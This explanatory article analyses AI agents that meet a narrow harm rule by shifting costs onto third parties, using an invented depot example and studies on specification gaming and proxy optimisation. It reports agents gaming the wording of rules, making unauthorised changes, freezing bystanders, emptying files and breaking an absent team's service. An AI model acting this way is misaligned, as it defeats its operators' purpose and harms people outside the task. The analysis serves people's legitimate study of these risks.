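# Rule-following AI agents that meet harm constraints by shifting costs onto third parties

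## What does it mean to obey a harm rule by moving the cost to someone else?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, such as placing orders, drawing up rotas or paying bills. The people who deploy an agent often forbid it to harm a particular group. The agent can obey this rule and still reach its goal by shifting the cost onto people the rule does not mention. Those people may then react in ways that shift part of the cost back onto the protected group.

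Suppose a delivery company tells a scheduling agent to save $100 a day without taking any action that lowers the warehouse workers' pay or adds to their work. The agent saves the money and follows the rule by paying an outside haulage contractor $100 a day less. The contractor absorbs $20 of the loss, and its drivers lose $50. The remaining $30 falls on the warehouse workers, who now unload the contractor's lorries without pay because the contractor has stopped doing it.

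| Party (invented figures, per day) | When the agent cuts the payment | After everyone has responded |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery company | gains 100 | gains 100 |
| Haulage contractor | loses 100 | loses 20 |
| Contractor's drivers | 0 | lose 50 |
| Warehouse workers | 0 | lose 30 |

The company's rule covers only the middle column, where the workers' direct burden is 0. A direct burden is the loss that the agent's action causes with nobody acting in between. The workers' final burden, the loss they bear after everyone has responded, is 30. Economists call the division of the final burden among the parties its incidence, which here is 20, 50 and 30.

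The example makes the losses add up exactly to the company's gain to keep the arithmetic simple. At a real depot, an hour of unpaid unloading could cost the workers more than it saves the contractor, and with a longer chain of firms, you would have to calculate each party's gain or loss.

### Displacement and pass-through

Displacement is the cost that third parties bear instead of the protected party. In the example it is 70, of which the contractor bears 20 and the drivers bear 50. Pass-through is the share of a cost that its first recipient hands on to others. The contractor first received the 100 and handed on 80, so its pass-through is 80%. Of that 80, 50 went to the drivers and 30 went back to the people the rule protects.

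The workers' final burden and the displacement should be distinguished because a remedy for the workers' 30 can increase the displacement. Suppose the company amends the haulage contract to require the contractor to go on unloading. The workers' final burden falls to 0, but the contractor still receives 100 less and has to cover the 30 another way, most likely from its own profit or its drivers' pay. Displacement would then rise from 70 to 100.

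### Rules and parties

A harm constraint is a rule that limits the harm an agent may cause while it pursues its objective. Anthropic includes one in the constitution it publishes for its Claude models. When a client's wishes conflict with the wellbeing of outsiders, Claude should act like a builder who gives clients what they want but respects the safety codes that protect other people. The rule is broad and explicitly mentions third parties. The constitution also treats direct harm as generally worse than harm that occurs through someone else's free action. For example, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more to blame than one who teaches lockpicking to someone who later commits a burglary.

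The delivery company's rule, as its agent applies it, is much narrower. It is a direct harm constraint, which counts only harm that the agent's own actions do to the protected party, with no one acting in between. The protected party is the person or group the constraint names, here the warehouse workers. One could object that cutting the contractor's payment did add to their work, though indirectly. Whether the rule should cover indirect harm is a dispute about causation and responsibility that its wording alone does not settle.

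A third party is anyone affected who is not the agent's user, its owner, or the protected party. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing agents to the people behind them, describes a badly configured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to an outside service. This slows the service for its other users, who are third parties.

An intermediary is a person, firm or other agent whose response passes a cost on to someone else. In Equitable Growth's *The links between stagnating wages and buyer power in U.S. supply chains*, the sociologist Nathan Wilmers describes one such firm, the Arkansas shirt maker Farris Fashion. It came to depend entirely on sales to Walmart in the 1980s. Walmart kept pressing for lower prices, and jobs at the Farris factory stayed badly paid. The haulage contractor in the example is also an intermediary, and it is a third party too because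 it bears a cost of 20 itself.

An externality is an effect on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The textbook case is pollution. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) gives the example of a firm that makes aluminium and sells it to another firm. The pollution harms other people, but neither firm has to take that harm into account, so they trade more aluminium than would be best for society as a whole.

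Externality and displacement overlap but are not the same. The contractor had at least some say in the new price, because its agreement was needed, while the drivers and the warehouse workers had none. On a strict reading, the externality in the example is therefore 80, the losses of the drivers and the workers, while the displacement is 70. How freely the contractor agreed depends on how easily it could find other customers.

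Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of an objective or rule while defeating its purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a simulated robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent turned the block upside down instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to a badly specified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm.

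Language models behave similarly in office-like settings. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, told models to send each customer a link for rating the conversation, and measured how much more often the models left it out when the customer was angry. Every frontier model they tested gamed its instructions at least some of the time in most of the eight settings of this kind.

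Whether the scheduling agent is gaming its rule depends on what the company wanted from the rule. If the purpose was to leave the workers no worse off, the 30 they bear defeats it, but the 70 that falls on others does not. The 70 would count as gaming only if the company had a wider purpose, such as that the savings at the depot should not come at other people's expense, and had named the workers because they came to mind first.

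### Breaches, accidents and real savings

If the agent had put unpaid unloading on the workers' rota, it would have broken the rule. The workers might lose the same 30, but a supervisor who reviewed the agent's actions would find the instruction. When the contractor passes the cost on to them, the supervisor would find only a lower payment to another firm.

An accident is also harder to predict. Suppose the contractor accepts the lower price and carries on as before, but then a flood closes the main road and the warehouse workers have to stay late. Nobody could have predicted the late shift from the price cut. In the unloading case, anyone who asked how a haulage firm would cope with losing 100 a day could have guessed that it would start to trim its services, even if the agent never asked.

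The scheduling agent also did not make an execution error, because it understood its task and carried it out as written. OpenAI's published rules of conduct for its models (2025) have a separate heading for execution errors, where the model understands the task but carries it out wrongly, for instance by giving an incorrect dose of a medicine.

A real saving uses fewer resources. For example, the agent could have replanned the routes to deliver the same parcels with less fuel, without anyone working longer or earning less. The filling station would lose its margin on the unsold fuel, but the fuel would still be available to someone else, so the net gain across everyone would be close to 100. The net gain from the price cut is 0, because the company gains only what other people lose. Many measures in real businesses will mix the two, so how much of the 100 is a real saving depends on which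 measures the agent chooses.

All of these comparisons need a baseline, an alternative course of events against which to judge whether an outcome did harm. If the contractor was about to give up unloading anyway, the price cut did not cause the workers' 30. Economists ran into this problem early. Berger (2013), in *The Making of the Institutional Theory of Social Costs*, reconstructs an exchange between the American economist John Maurice Clark and his younger colleague Karl William Kapp, whose 1950 book examined the costs that private firms leave others to pay. Clark praised the book but wondered whether Kapp had attributed to private enterprise some costs that arise from modern production under any form of organisation.

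### Why it needs no intent to evade

The example works even if neither the agent nor the company wants to get round the rule. Clark's own account of cost-shifting, which Berger traces to his work on overhead costs in the 1920s, didn't require that motive either. A worker has to eat whether or not the factory runs. A firm that lays people off in a slump treats their upkeep as a cost it can stop paying, and the workers themselves or society then have to bear it. The firm is only doing its accounts, and laws and institutions determine which costs appear in them.

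Research on human firms has also found something close to the first step of the example. Leung, Li and Sun (2020), in *Labor Unionization and Supply-Chain Partners' Performance*, studied what happens to a firm's suppliers after its workers vote in a union. A union makes labour costs harder to cut, so a firm under pressure has reason to look for savings elsewhere. They used 831 American union elections, affecting 232 customer firms and 1,662 suppliers, and compared votes that narrowly passed with votes that narrowly failed, since chance plays a large part in the outcome of a close vote. In the year after a successful vote, the operating margin of dependent suppliers fell by 6.9 percentage points. The suppliers' costs hardly changed, but they were getting lower prices, and the loss was larger where the customer had more bargaining power.

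Wilmers's figures for Equitable Growth offer some evidence for the next step, from supplier to worker. Among publicly traded American companies, a 10% increase in a supplier's reliance on dominant buyers was associated with 1.2% lower wages. This is only an association, but it holds after controlling for productivity and bargaining within the firm, and mergers among buyers also lowered suppliers' wages. Neither study traces a cost back to the workers who were originally protected, and neither provides an equivalent of the 30 in the example.

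We have even less reason to look for a motive in software. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, start from the economic theory of delegation, in which an employee's decisions drift from the employer's wishes because their interests differ. They point out that an artificial agent's decisions also drift, even though it has no interests of its own. Nobody can write an objective down completely, and the agent optimises what is written. For example, an agent told to resolve tickets quickly closes them unresolved. It may also act on information that its owner never sees, and the owner usually sees the results but not the steps that led to them. At the depot, for example, the manager sees a saving of 100 and an unchanged payroll.

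Intent may still matter a good deal for blame. It has no bearing on who ends up paying.

### Direct and social alignment

Researchers define alignment as the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to pursue, which leaves open which people. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that one should always ask whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct from social alignment, which fits cost-shifting well. A system is directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever externalities it imposes on others. It is socially aligned when its goals are consistent with those of society at large, taking into account the wellbeing of everyone it affects.

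The same outcome can be a failure of direct alignment or of social alignment, depending on whether the operator accepts it. In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, a man called Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network for longer, and it increases political polarisation. If Mark is dismayed, they class the case as a failure of direct alignment, because he gave the system too narrow a goal and got a side effect he did not want. If he finds out and carries on, they class it as a failure of social alignment, because the system does what he wants but harms other people.

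The workers' 30 can be sorted the same way, by what the company wanted. If it sincerely wanted its workers to be no worse off, it has a direct alignment problem, because it had the right aim but conveyed it badly, as a rule about the agent's own actions. If it wanted only to be able to say it had a rule, the 30 is a matter for social alignment alone. In both cases, the 70 on the contractor and the drivers falls outside direct alignment unless the company happens to care about them.

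Social alignment weighs all the losses, including the workers' 30, against the company's gain. It does not require eliminating every externality. Korinek and Balwit note that most societies accept it as fair competition when a firm improves its product and takes customers from its rivals. They also doubt that a society ever has a complete ranking of outcomes, so social alignment can only mean respecting preferences that are broadly shared. In the depot case, people would probably accept the contractor's 20 as hard bargaining, but they would agree much less about the drivers' 50.

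The two kinds of failure also differ in who has a reason to fix them. Once the company learns about the unloading, it can pay the workers 30 for it and still keep 70 of its saving. That 70 is what the contractor and the drivers have lost, and the company will give it up only if it cares about them or someone outside the company forces it to.

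## Why would an agent that follows the rule shift the cost?

An agent shifts the cost when that is the easiest way to reach its goal without breaking the rule. The usual way of combining a goal with a rule can make this the easiest option because it doesn't count losses to third parties.

Engineers often write the combination as a constrained optimisation problem: among the actions the rule allows, find the one that scores highest on the objective. For the scheduling agent, let G(a) be the company's gain from an action a, and let H(a) be the harm that the action does directly to the warehouse workers. The agent's problem is then to

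maximise G(a) subject to H(a) ≤ h,

where h is the most harm the rule allows. The delivery company set h at 0.

One can often replace the limit in such a problem with a penalty on harm. The agent then maximises G(a) − λH(a), where λ is the penalty per unit of harm, set just high enough to keep the agent within the limit. Economists call λ a shadow price. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, used this method to steer a language model without retraining it. One model scored each candidate reply for helpfulness and another scored it for harmfulness. They used a small set of prompts to estimate the λ that would keep average harm within a chosen limit, then ranked replies by helpfulness minus λ times harmfulness.

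In such a ranking, a harm that the second model does not measure costs a reply nothing. The same goes for the depot. Let O(a) be every other loss that follows from the action, including the 30 that comes back to the workers through the contractor. The agent's full score is

G(a) − λH(a) − 0 × O(a).

O(a), the loss to outsiders, has zero weight because neither the objective nor the rule includes it. Nobody chose that weight, and it stays at zero until someone adds a term to the objective or writes another rule. Outsiders' losses can still influence the agent if they come back to the company as a cost, for instance because an angry contractor delivers late, but then they are already part of G(a).

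Better forecasting would not stop the agent from shifting the cost. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a paper on agents that plan with a learned simulator, distinguishes prediction errors from specification errors, in which the criterion for judging plans leaves out a hazard. The scheduling agent could predict the unpaid unloading time to the minute and still cut the contractor's payment, because that prediction does not affect its score.

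### Three ways to save 100

Saving the 100 also costs the company something. Suppose the agent can choose between three methods. Reorganising the company's own routes costs 80 in planning and disruption. Cutting warehouse pay costs 10, because the company has to replace the workers who leave. Cutting the contractor's payment costs 20 in negotiating time and less flexible service.

| Way to save 100 (invented figures, per day) | Cost to the company | Company's net gain | Losses to others | Total for everyone |
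|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorganise the routes | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Cut warehouse pay | 10 | 90 | 100 | −10 |
| Squeeze the contractor | 20 | 80 | 100 | −20 |

With no rule, the agent cuts pay and nets 90. The direct harm constraint rules out that option, so the agent squeezes the contractor, which nets 80. Reorganising the routes, which the company may have hoped for, nets only 20. The workers gain from the rule, since they lose 30 instead of 100, but everyone together is worse off by 20 instead of 10, if a dollar counts the same whoever loses it.

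The agent prefers to squeeze the contractor only because the rule treats the two groups differently. If the company banned both cuts, the agent would reorganise. If it allowed both, or put the same price on both, squeezing the contractor would never be the best choice, because cutting pay raises the same 100 and costs 10 less.

The contractor route also makes the rule look cheap to obey. Obeying it costs the company 10, the difference between 90 and 80, so the shadow price of harm to the workers is 0.1 per dollar. Without the contractor route, obeying the rule would cost 70 and the shadow price would be 0.7. A company that finds its harm rule surprisingly cheap to obey should perhaps check whether the harm has shifted to someone else.

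Now suppose someone puts a charge of t on every dollar the agent takes from the contractor. Squeezing then nets 80 − 100t, and the agent switches to reorganising only when

80 − 100t < 20, which means t > 0.6.

A charge of 0.5 costs the company 50 a day but doesn't change the agent's choice. The charge would have to exceed 0.6 to do that, because the company's next-best option is 60 worse and squeezing takes 100 from the drivers. This threshold doesn't depend on how badly the cut hurts the drivers. A charge of 1 would count the outsiders' losses in full, and squeezing would then net −20.

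### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general result about incomplete objectives. They describe the world by L attributes, and a person prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person cannot describe everything to a robot, so the robot gets a proxy, an objective that includes only some of the attributes. The robot then keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as far as possible.

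If this process settles, every attribute that the proxy omits ends up at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could improve its score by lowering that attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise one that counts, so the process would not have settled.

That outcome need not be terrible for the person, but the main theorem gives a condition under which it becomes arbitrarily bad. Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every utility level u, the states that respect the resource limit and give the person at least u must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. If so, then for any incomplete proxy and any utility level, however low, the robot eventually pushes the person below that level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is also necessary,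 so without it this result is not guaranteed.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, but include only the first two in the proxy. Total value rises at first and then falls. Whichever two attributes the proxy includes, the designers end up worse off than when they started.

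The proviso about floors matters. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example with two attributes, happiness and beauty, in which the proxy counts only happiness. If the world starts with 3 of each, it ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, so the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If it starts with 2 of each, it ends in the same place, but the total rises from 4. Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although optimising a proxy can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

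Neth's own condition is easier to apply. If some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every possible world in which it is at its floor is worse than today's, then optimising the proxy eventually leaves the person worse off than doing nothing. Neth suggests picturing the attributes as people bargaining over fixed resources, with nobody representing the omitted ones. The contractor's drivers fit this picture well. A world in which they earned nothing would very probably be worse than the present one, however much the company saved.

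Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its current level, any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. Alternatively, the person can regularly revise the proxy to list the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use. This guarantees improvement only if the robot moves in small steps and wastes nothing. If the robot might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, the person does best to switch it off immediately. Combining the two remedies, with a fresh choice of attributes at each step, leads to the best possible state. Neth replies that this requires measuring the attributes people left out because they were hard to measure.

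### From an incomplete objective to an incomplete rule

The scheduling agent's objective leaves out some attributes, like that of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot, but its constraint also leaves out some people. Extending their result to constraints is an inference their paper does not draw, but its short proof still works. If their model included a rule that kept one attribute, the workers' pay, at or above its present level, the robot could still lower any attribute that neither the objective nor the rule covers and use the freed resources to raise its score. Those attributes would therefore still end at their minimum values if the process settles. At the depot, they include the contractor's margin, the drivers' pay and, because the rule counts only direct harm, the time the workers spend unloading.

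The theorem is a weaker guide to the size of the damage, because it describes a robot that optimises without end, while the scheduling agent stops at 100 a day. A contractor under too much pressure will also close or find other customers, which limits its losses. The model does not predict who loses first. In the example, it is whoever the company can pressure at the least cost to itself.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) is closer to the depot case because it examines a fault in the constraint. A language model writes several candidate replies, a filter removes those it rates as unsafe, and the system returns the remaining reply with the highest reward score. The filter sometimes passes an unsafe reply. Suppose there is a 1% chance that each candidate is unsafe, passes the filter and outscores every possible safe reply. With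 100 candidates, the system returns an unsafe reply at least 63% of the time, and with 500, at least 99%. Even a filter that is very accurate on average does not prevent this, because a few errors on the highest-scoring replies are enough to cause it.

The result depends on the unsafe replies that pass the filter having more of the very high scores than the safe ones. Something similar is plausible at the depot, because taking 100 from someone is easier than finding 100 in real savings. If the harmless plans scored highest, a longer search would find those instead. The depot's rule also differs from the filter because it allows the price cut by design, while the filter passes unsafe replies by mistake. How trained systems treat outsiders has to be tested by experiment, but *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects anecdotes about optimisers, concludes that they can exploit every degree of freedom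 their surroundings offer.

Adding the missing people to the calculation may not be enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to an agent that values everything its designers value but trades the attributes off at different rates. For example, a restaurant agent that cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The paper proves that such agents can exist, not that training is likely to produce them, and the result depends heavily on which combinations of outcomes are possible. The charge of 0.5 on the contractor route is a small example of the same problem, because the agent takes the contractor's losses into account and still imposes them.

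### Why nobody can write the complete rule

The delivery company could try to list everyone its agent might hurt and every way the harm might reach them. Economists and lawyers have long studied why such attempts fail. A complete contract would state what each side must do, and what it gets, in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, list the reasons real contracts are incomplete and argue that the objectives people give to AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons. People cannot think of every situation. Working out and drafting another clause may cost more than it is worth. Courts cannot check some of the facts that matter. People also sometimes leave gaps on purpose, because they expect to know more later and to renegotiate, or to let a judge fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified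 rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

The depot manager who wrote the rule may never have noticed that the contractor's drivers did the unloading. Even if she had, she would still need to think of the other services a haulage firm could trim, such as taking back empty pallets or waiting when a load is late. She cannot inspect the contractor's books, which show the drivers' pay. The contractor also decides how to respond after she has written the rule, and may do something nobody has thought of yet. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) likewise points out that nobody can go through every possible output of a language model and specify how good it would be.

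The gap may grow as agents become more capable. Wang and Huang (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that each new tool an agent receives can interact with the tools it already has. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. If a fixed fraction of these pairs can go wrong, each in its own way, and people's checking effort grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of the agent's work that they check shrinks towards zero. Chains of firms pose a similar problem, since anyone who receives a cost may be able to pass it to several others.

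A rule against harming anyone would not need to list the people it protects, but someone would still have to decide what counts as harm and find out when it happens.

### When the cost does not shift

An agent that follows the rule need not shift the cost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against assuming that every proxy turns harmful, because the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. Changing the numbers in the depot example shows how much the outcome depends on them.

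If better planning software cut the cost of reorganising the routes from 80 to 15, this real saving would net 85 and the agent would leave the contractor alone. That holds only because the agent stops once it has saved 100. An agent told to save as much as possible would reorganise the routes and also shift costs onto the contractor, since each adds to the total.

A contractor with plenty of other customers can refuse the lower price, or accept it and retaliate with late deliveries. If the company expects retaliation to cost it more than 60 a day, squeezing the contractor nets less than 20 and the agent reorganises instead. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe how people use such private sanctions to enforce agreements that no court would, by ending a valuable relationship or spreading word of bad conduct. The study of union elections and suppliers is consistent with this. But private sanctions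 protect only people who have something to withhold, and the drivers have no contract with the delivery company. A sanction also works only if it lowers the agent's score, so the agent will ignore late deliveries that another department pays for.

The agent's objective may already give some weight to other people, but too little to change what it does. In Wang and Huang's model, an agent's behaviour depends partly on the evaluation it faces and partly on the aims it has internalised from its owner. Only the internalised aims lead it to put effort into anything the evaluation doesn't measure. Suppose the delivery company values a dollar lost by an outsider as much as a dollar of its own, and the agent has internalised half of that concern. The agent then counts the outsiders' loss of 100 as 50. Squeezing the contractor scores 30, which still beats the 20 from reorganising. Unless the agent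 has internalised more than 0.6 of the company's concern, it behaves the same as an agent that has internalised none.

Finally, an agent might interpret the rule by its purpose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that is rewarded only for moving boxes across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. A human mover on the same terms would walk around the vase, because she understands that her contract includes unwritten terms and that she could lose money or her reputation by ignoring them. *Overcoming Contractual Incompleteness* (Frydlinger and Hart, 2024) proposes guiding principles for dealing with gaps in long-term contracts between buyers and sellers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that anyone could give an agent a complete list of norms, because the right answer changes with the setting. If the boxes held medical equipment that injured patients urgently needed, nobody would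 care about the vase. They think an agent would have to consult the norms around it, as the mover does.

A scheduling agent that considered the purpose of its rule would probably treat the unpaid unloading as a breach. But if it decided that the company wanted to protect only the warehouse workers, it could still shift the cost onto the contractor, as long as it wrote the unloading into the new contract.

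## Do AI systems shift costs onto outsiders in experiments?

Experiments support two parts of the argument. AI agents often leave outsiders worse off when nothing in their goals or instructions protects those people, and language models often satisfy the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. None of the studies below tests both together by forbidding harm to one party and measuring the harm to everyone else.

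### Bystanders in a small grid world

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained software assistants to help a simulated user in a world that also contained a bystander. Each world is a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal square, score a point and get a new goal. The assistant can move boxes to clear or block their paths. It is rewarded only for helping the user, so the bystander's losses have zero weight in its training.

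Yang and colleagues measured harm as a loss of empowerment, the extent to which someone's own actions determine where they end up. Over the next H steps from a state s, a person's empowerment is

E(s) = I(A; S_H | s),

the mutual information between the actions A that they take and the state S_H that they reach. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. Suppose someone picks one of four moves at random. If each move leads to a different square, knowing the move tells you exactly which of the four they reach, and E is 2 bits. If boxes block every move, they stay where they were whatever they choose, and E is 0. The experiments looked three steps ahead.

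Let J(π) be the bystander's empowerment added up over a whole run with assistant π, with later steps counting slightly less. The assistant disempowers the bystander if

J(π_ref) − J(π) > 0,

where π_ref is a reference assistant that acts at random in the same world. The random assistant is therefore the baseline for harm.

They also proved a condition under which the trained assistant must disempower the bystander. Call an action a trade-off if it raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's. Suppose the trained assistant takes trade-offs more often than the random one, by a total of η over the run, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least δ. Suppose also that everything else the trained assistant does differently raises the bystander's empowerment by at most ε. Then the trained assistant disempowers the bystander whenever ηδ > ε. The result comes almost directly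 from adding up these gains and losses, but it shows that the harm depends on how often the assistant takes trade-offs, and not only on whether the environment makes them possible.

The main experiment used 400 randomly generated layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. On each layout, one assistant was trained to maximise the user's empowerment without guessing what the user wanted, and another was trained to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander.

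| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The rates of harm to the bystander run from 27% to 96%. On the same layouts, the choice of objective made a large difference for the two stronger kinds of assistant but no significant difference for the two weaker kinds. Greater ability did not always lead to more harm. An empowerment-maximising assistant that could move any box harmed the bystander less often than one that could reach only the boxes beside it, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user.

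In the last row, the assistants could freeze the bystander, stopping it from moving for three steps at a time, and the goal-inferring ones did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the user's goal, and freezing removes the noise. When the other assistant calculates the user's prospects, it already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so it has less to gain from stopping those movements. This explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits the general argument, because neither assistant had any reason to harm the bystander except that doing so helped with something else.

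In another layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box where it was because the user's goal never appeared there. The bystander ended up with less empowerment than it would have had with a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved the box, but no less than with no assistant. Some of the harm in the table may therefore be a failure to help, and a different baseline would give different percentages.

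The percentages also describe only these grids. The program that generated the layouts starts the user in places where boxes can trap it, which gives the assistant plenty to do. The bystander follows a fixed route-planning method and does not respond to the assistant, so nobody passes a cost on. The assistants also have no harm rule to obey. The study shows what happens to a person whom the objective omits (the O(a) term of the depot agent's score), but it cannot show whether a rule protecting someone else would leave that person worse off.

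As a remedy, Yang and colleagues also tried training the assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this joint objective on a separate set of 110 layouts. In 106 of these, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. With the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user's reward was significantly lower. The sum gives both people equal weight, and there is no agreed way to choose better weights. The assistant also has to know what actions each bystander could take, which becomes unrealistic when there are many bystanders.

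### Side effects of office and coding agents

The assistants in the grid world learned from scratch. Agents built on language models start with a lot of knowledge about what people consider acceptable, so one might expect them to take more care.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this with SABench, a set of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes the user has authorised. A program checks every change the agent makes against the list and counts any unauthorised change as collateral damage. Across 11 models and 2,211 runs, the agents reached the goal in 89.2% of runs and made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2%. Of the runs that reached the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change, which a test of task success alone would have missed. About half of the runs with collateral damage had effects visible outside the organisation,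 such as an email to a customer.

The rate was 38.8% on ambiguous tasks and 8.4% on unambiguous ones. In one ambiguous task, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about a plan, but there are two such emails. The instructions told the models to ask when a request was ambiguous, and SABench applies a strict standard, counting any change made before asking as a violation even if the agent happened to pick the right email. When people reviewed 13 of the ambiguous tasks, they agreed that the agent needed to ask in 10 of them.

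Models with similar task success could differ widely in how often they made unauthorised changes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both reached the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. In a smaller test with three models, a policy of confirming changes first cut violations by 52% to 71% but also reduced task success by 13 to 17 percentage points.

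SABench measures whether an agent had permission, not how much harm followed. Unlike the depot agent's price cut, most of these extra changes also do little to help the agent reach its goal. When the user asks for a reply to a customer and the agent also comments on an internal ticket, the reply puts no burden on anyone else. The results are good evidence that agents overstep while trying to help, but weak evidence that they shift the burden of a task onto outsiders.

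A coding benchmark comes closer in one respect, because it shows an agent satisfying an added requirement by doing damage that the requirement didn't mention. In *VERIHARM-BENCH*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) made small changes to 150 ordinary coding tasks and wrote a test for one particular harm in each. In one task, the user wants a script that merges two files and can run several times without adding the same content twice. The agent met that requirement by emptying the second file, which the user had never asked it to change. Frontier agents completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the harm tested for. This gap is weak evidence of how often such harms happen in ordinary work, since Chen and colleagues kept only tasks that had already led some agent to do the harm. The damage in the file example also fell on the user rather than a third party.

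### Rivals in a simulated market

Firms that compete for customers can gain directly from someone else's loss. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) placed eight simulated companies in one market for 500 days. Each company started with $500,000 in cash, and its manager set prices, bought stock, and spent money on marketing and research. A company's score was its final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus what it started with.

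To measure one agent's effect on the others, they ran the market twice with the same random seed and the other seven managers in the same positions. An AI agent ran the company in one version, and a manager following fixed rules ran it in the other. The externality on a rival is

the rival's score with the AI agent − the rival's score with the rule-based manager.

A negative figure therefore means the rival did worse because the AI agent was there. The other seven managers could adapt in both versions, so the figure includes their responses. The table gives averages over three seeds.

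| AI agent (thousands of dollars, compared with the rule-based manager) | Change for its own company | Change for the seven rivals together |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +116 | +350 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +132 | −221 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +23 | +134 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +14 | −98 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −53 | +109 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −55 | −518 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −327 | −131 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −460 | −180 |

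Of the four agents that beat the rule-based manager, two left their rivals worse off in total and two left them better off. GPT-5.6 Sol's rivals lost about $1.70 for every dollar it gained. GPT-6 Astra made nearly as much as Sol for its own company while its rivals' results improved, so success in this market evidently didn't require imposing losses on others. Three other agents did badly themselves and also left their rivals worse off.

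Yan and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the difference between the two GPT models. Sol won more customers than Astra, and on average its rivals lost more revenue than they saved by cutting spending. With Astra in the market, the rivals' savings were larger than their lost revenue. Yan and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they used only three seeds. Sol reduced the total for all eight companies in two of the three. Of the 56 effects of one agent on a particular rival, only four were reasonably stable across repeated runs.

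The results also depend on the baseline, because a more aggressive rule-based manager would have made every AI agent look gentler. As a check, Yan and colleagues changed the baseline to a manager that left the company's initial policies unchanged. For one seed, the effects of seven of the eight agents on the whole market kept the same sign.

Korinek and Balwit pointed out that most societies accept it when a firm loses customers to a better competitor. The score also leaves out the customers, who may have gained from lower prices. The simulator has no labour market, so no company could pass its losses on to its workers. CEO Arena is a good way to measure effects on others when everyone can respond, but it does not show whether a harm rule would shift more of the losses to the rivals.

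### Favours that harm an absent team

In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026), the harm falls on people who are clearly outsiders. Two language-model agents work on separate tasks in a shared codebase. Each owns some of the files, and sometimes one agent's task needs a change to a file that the other owns. Other teams depend on the same files but take no part in the conversation. A favour is a change that one agent makes outside the normal review process to help the other with its task. Nobody told the agents to do favours or rewarded them for doing so.

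Some of the tasks were traps, in which the obvious change would break an absent team's service but a safe change would serve the requesting agent just as well. Choudhury and colleagues counted a favour as harmful if the absent team's tests failed afterwards and passed again once they undid the favour. By this measure, 43.7% of the completed favours on trap tasks did avoidable harm.

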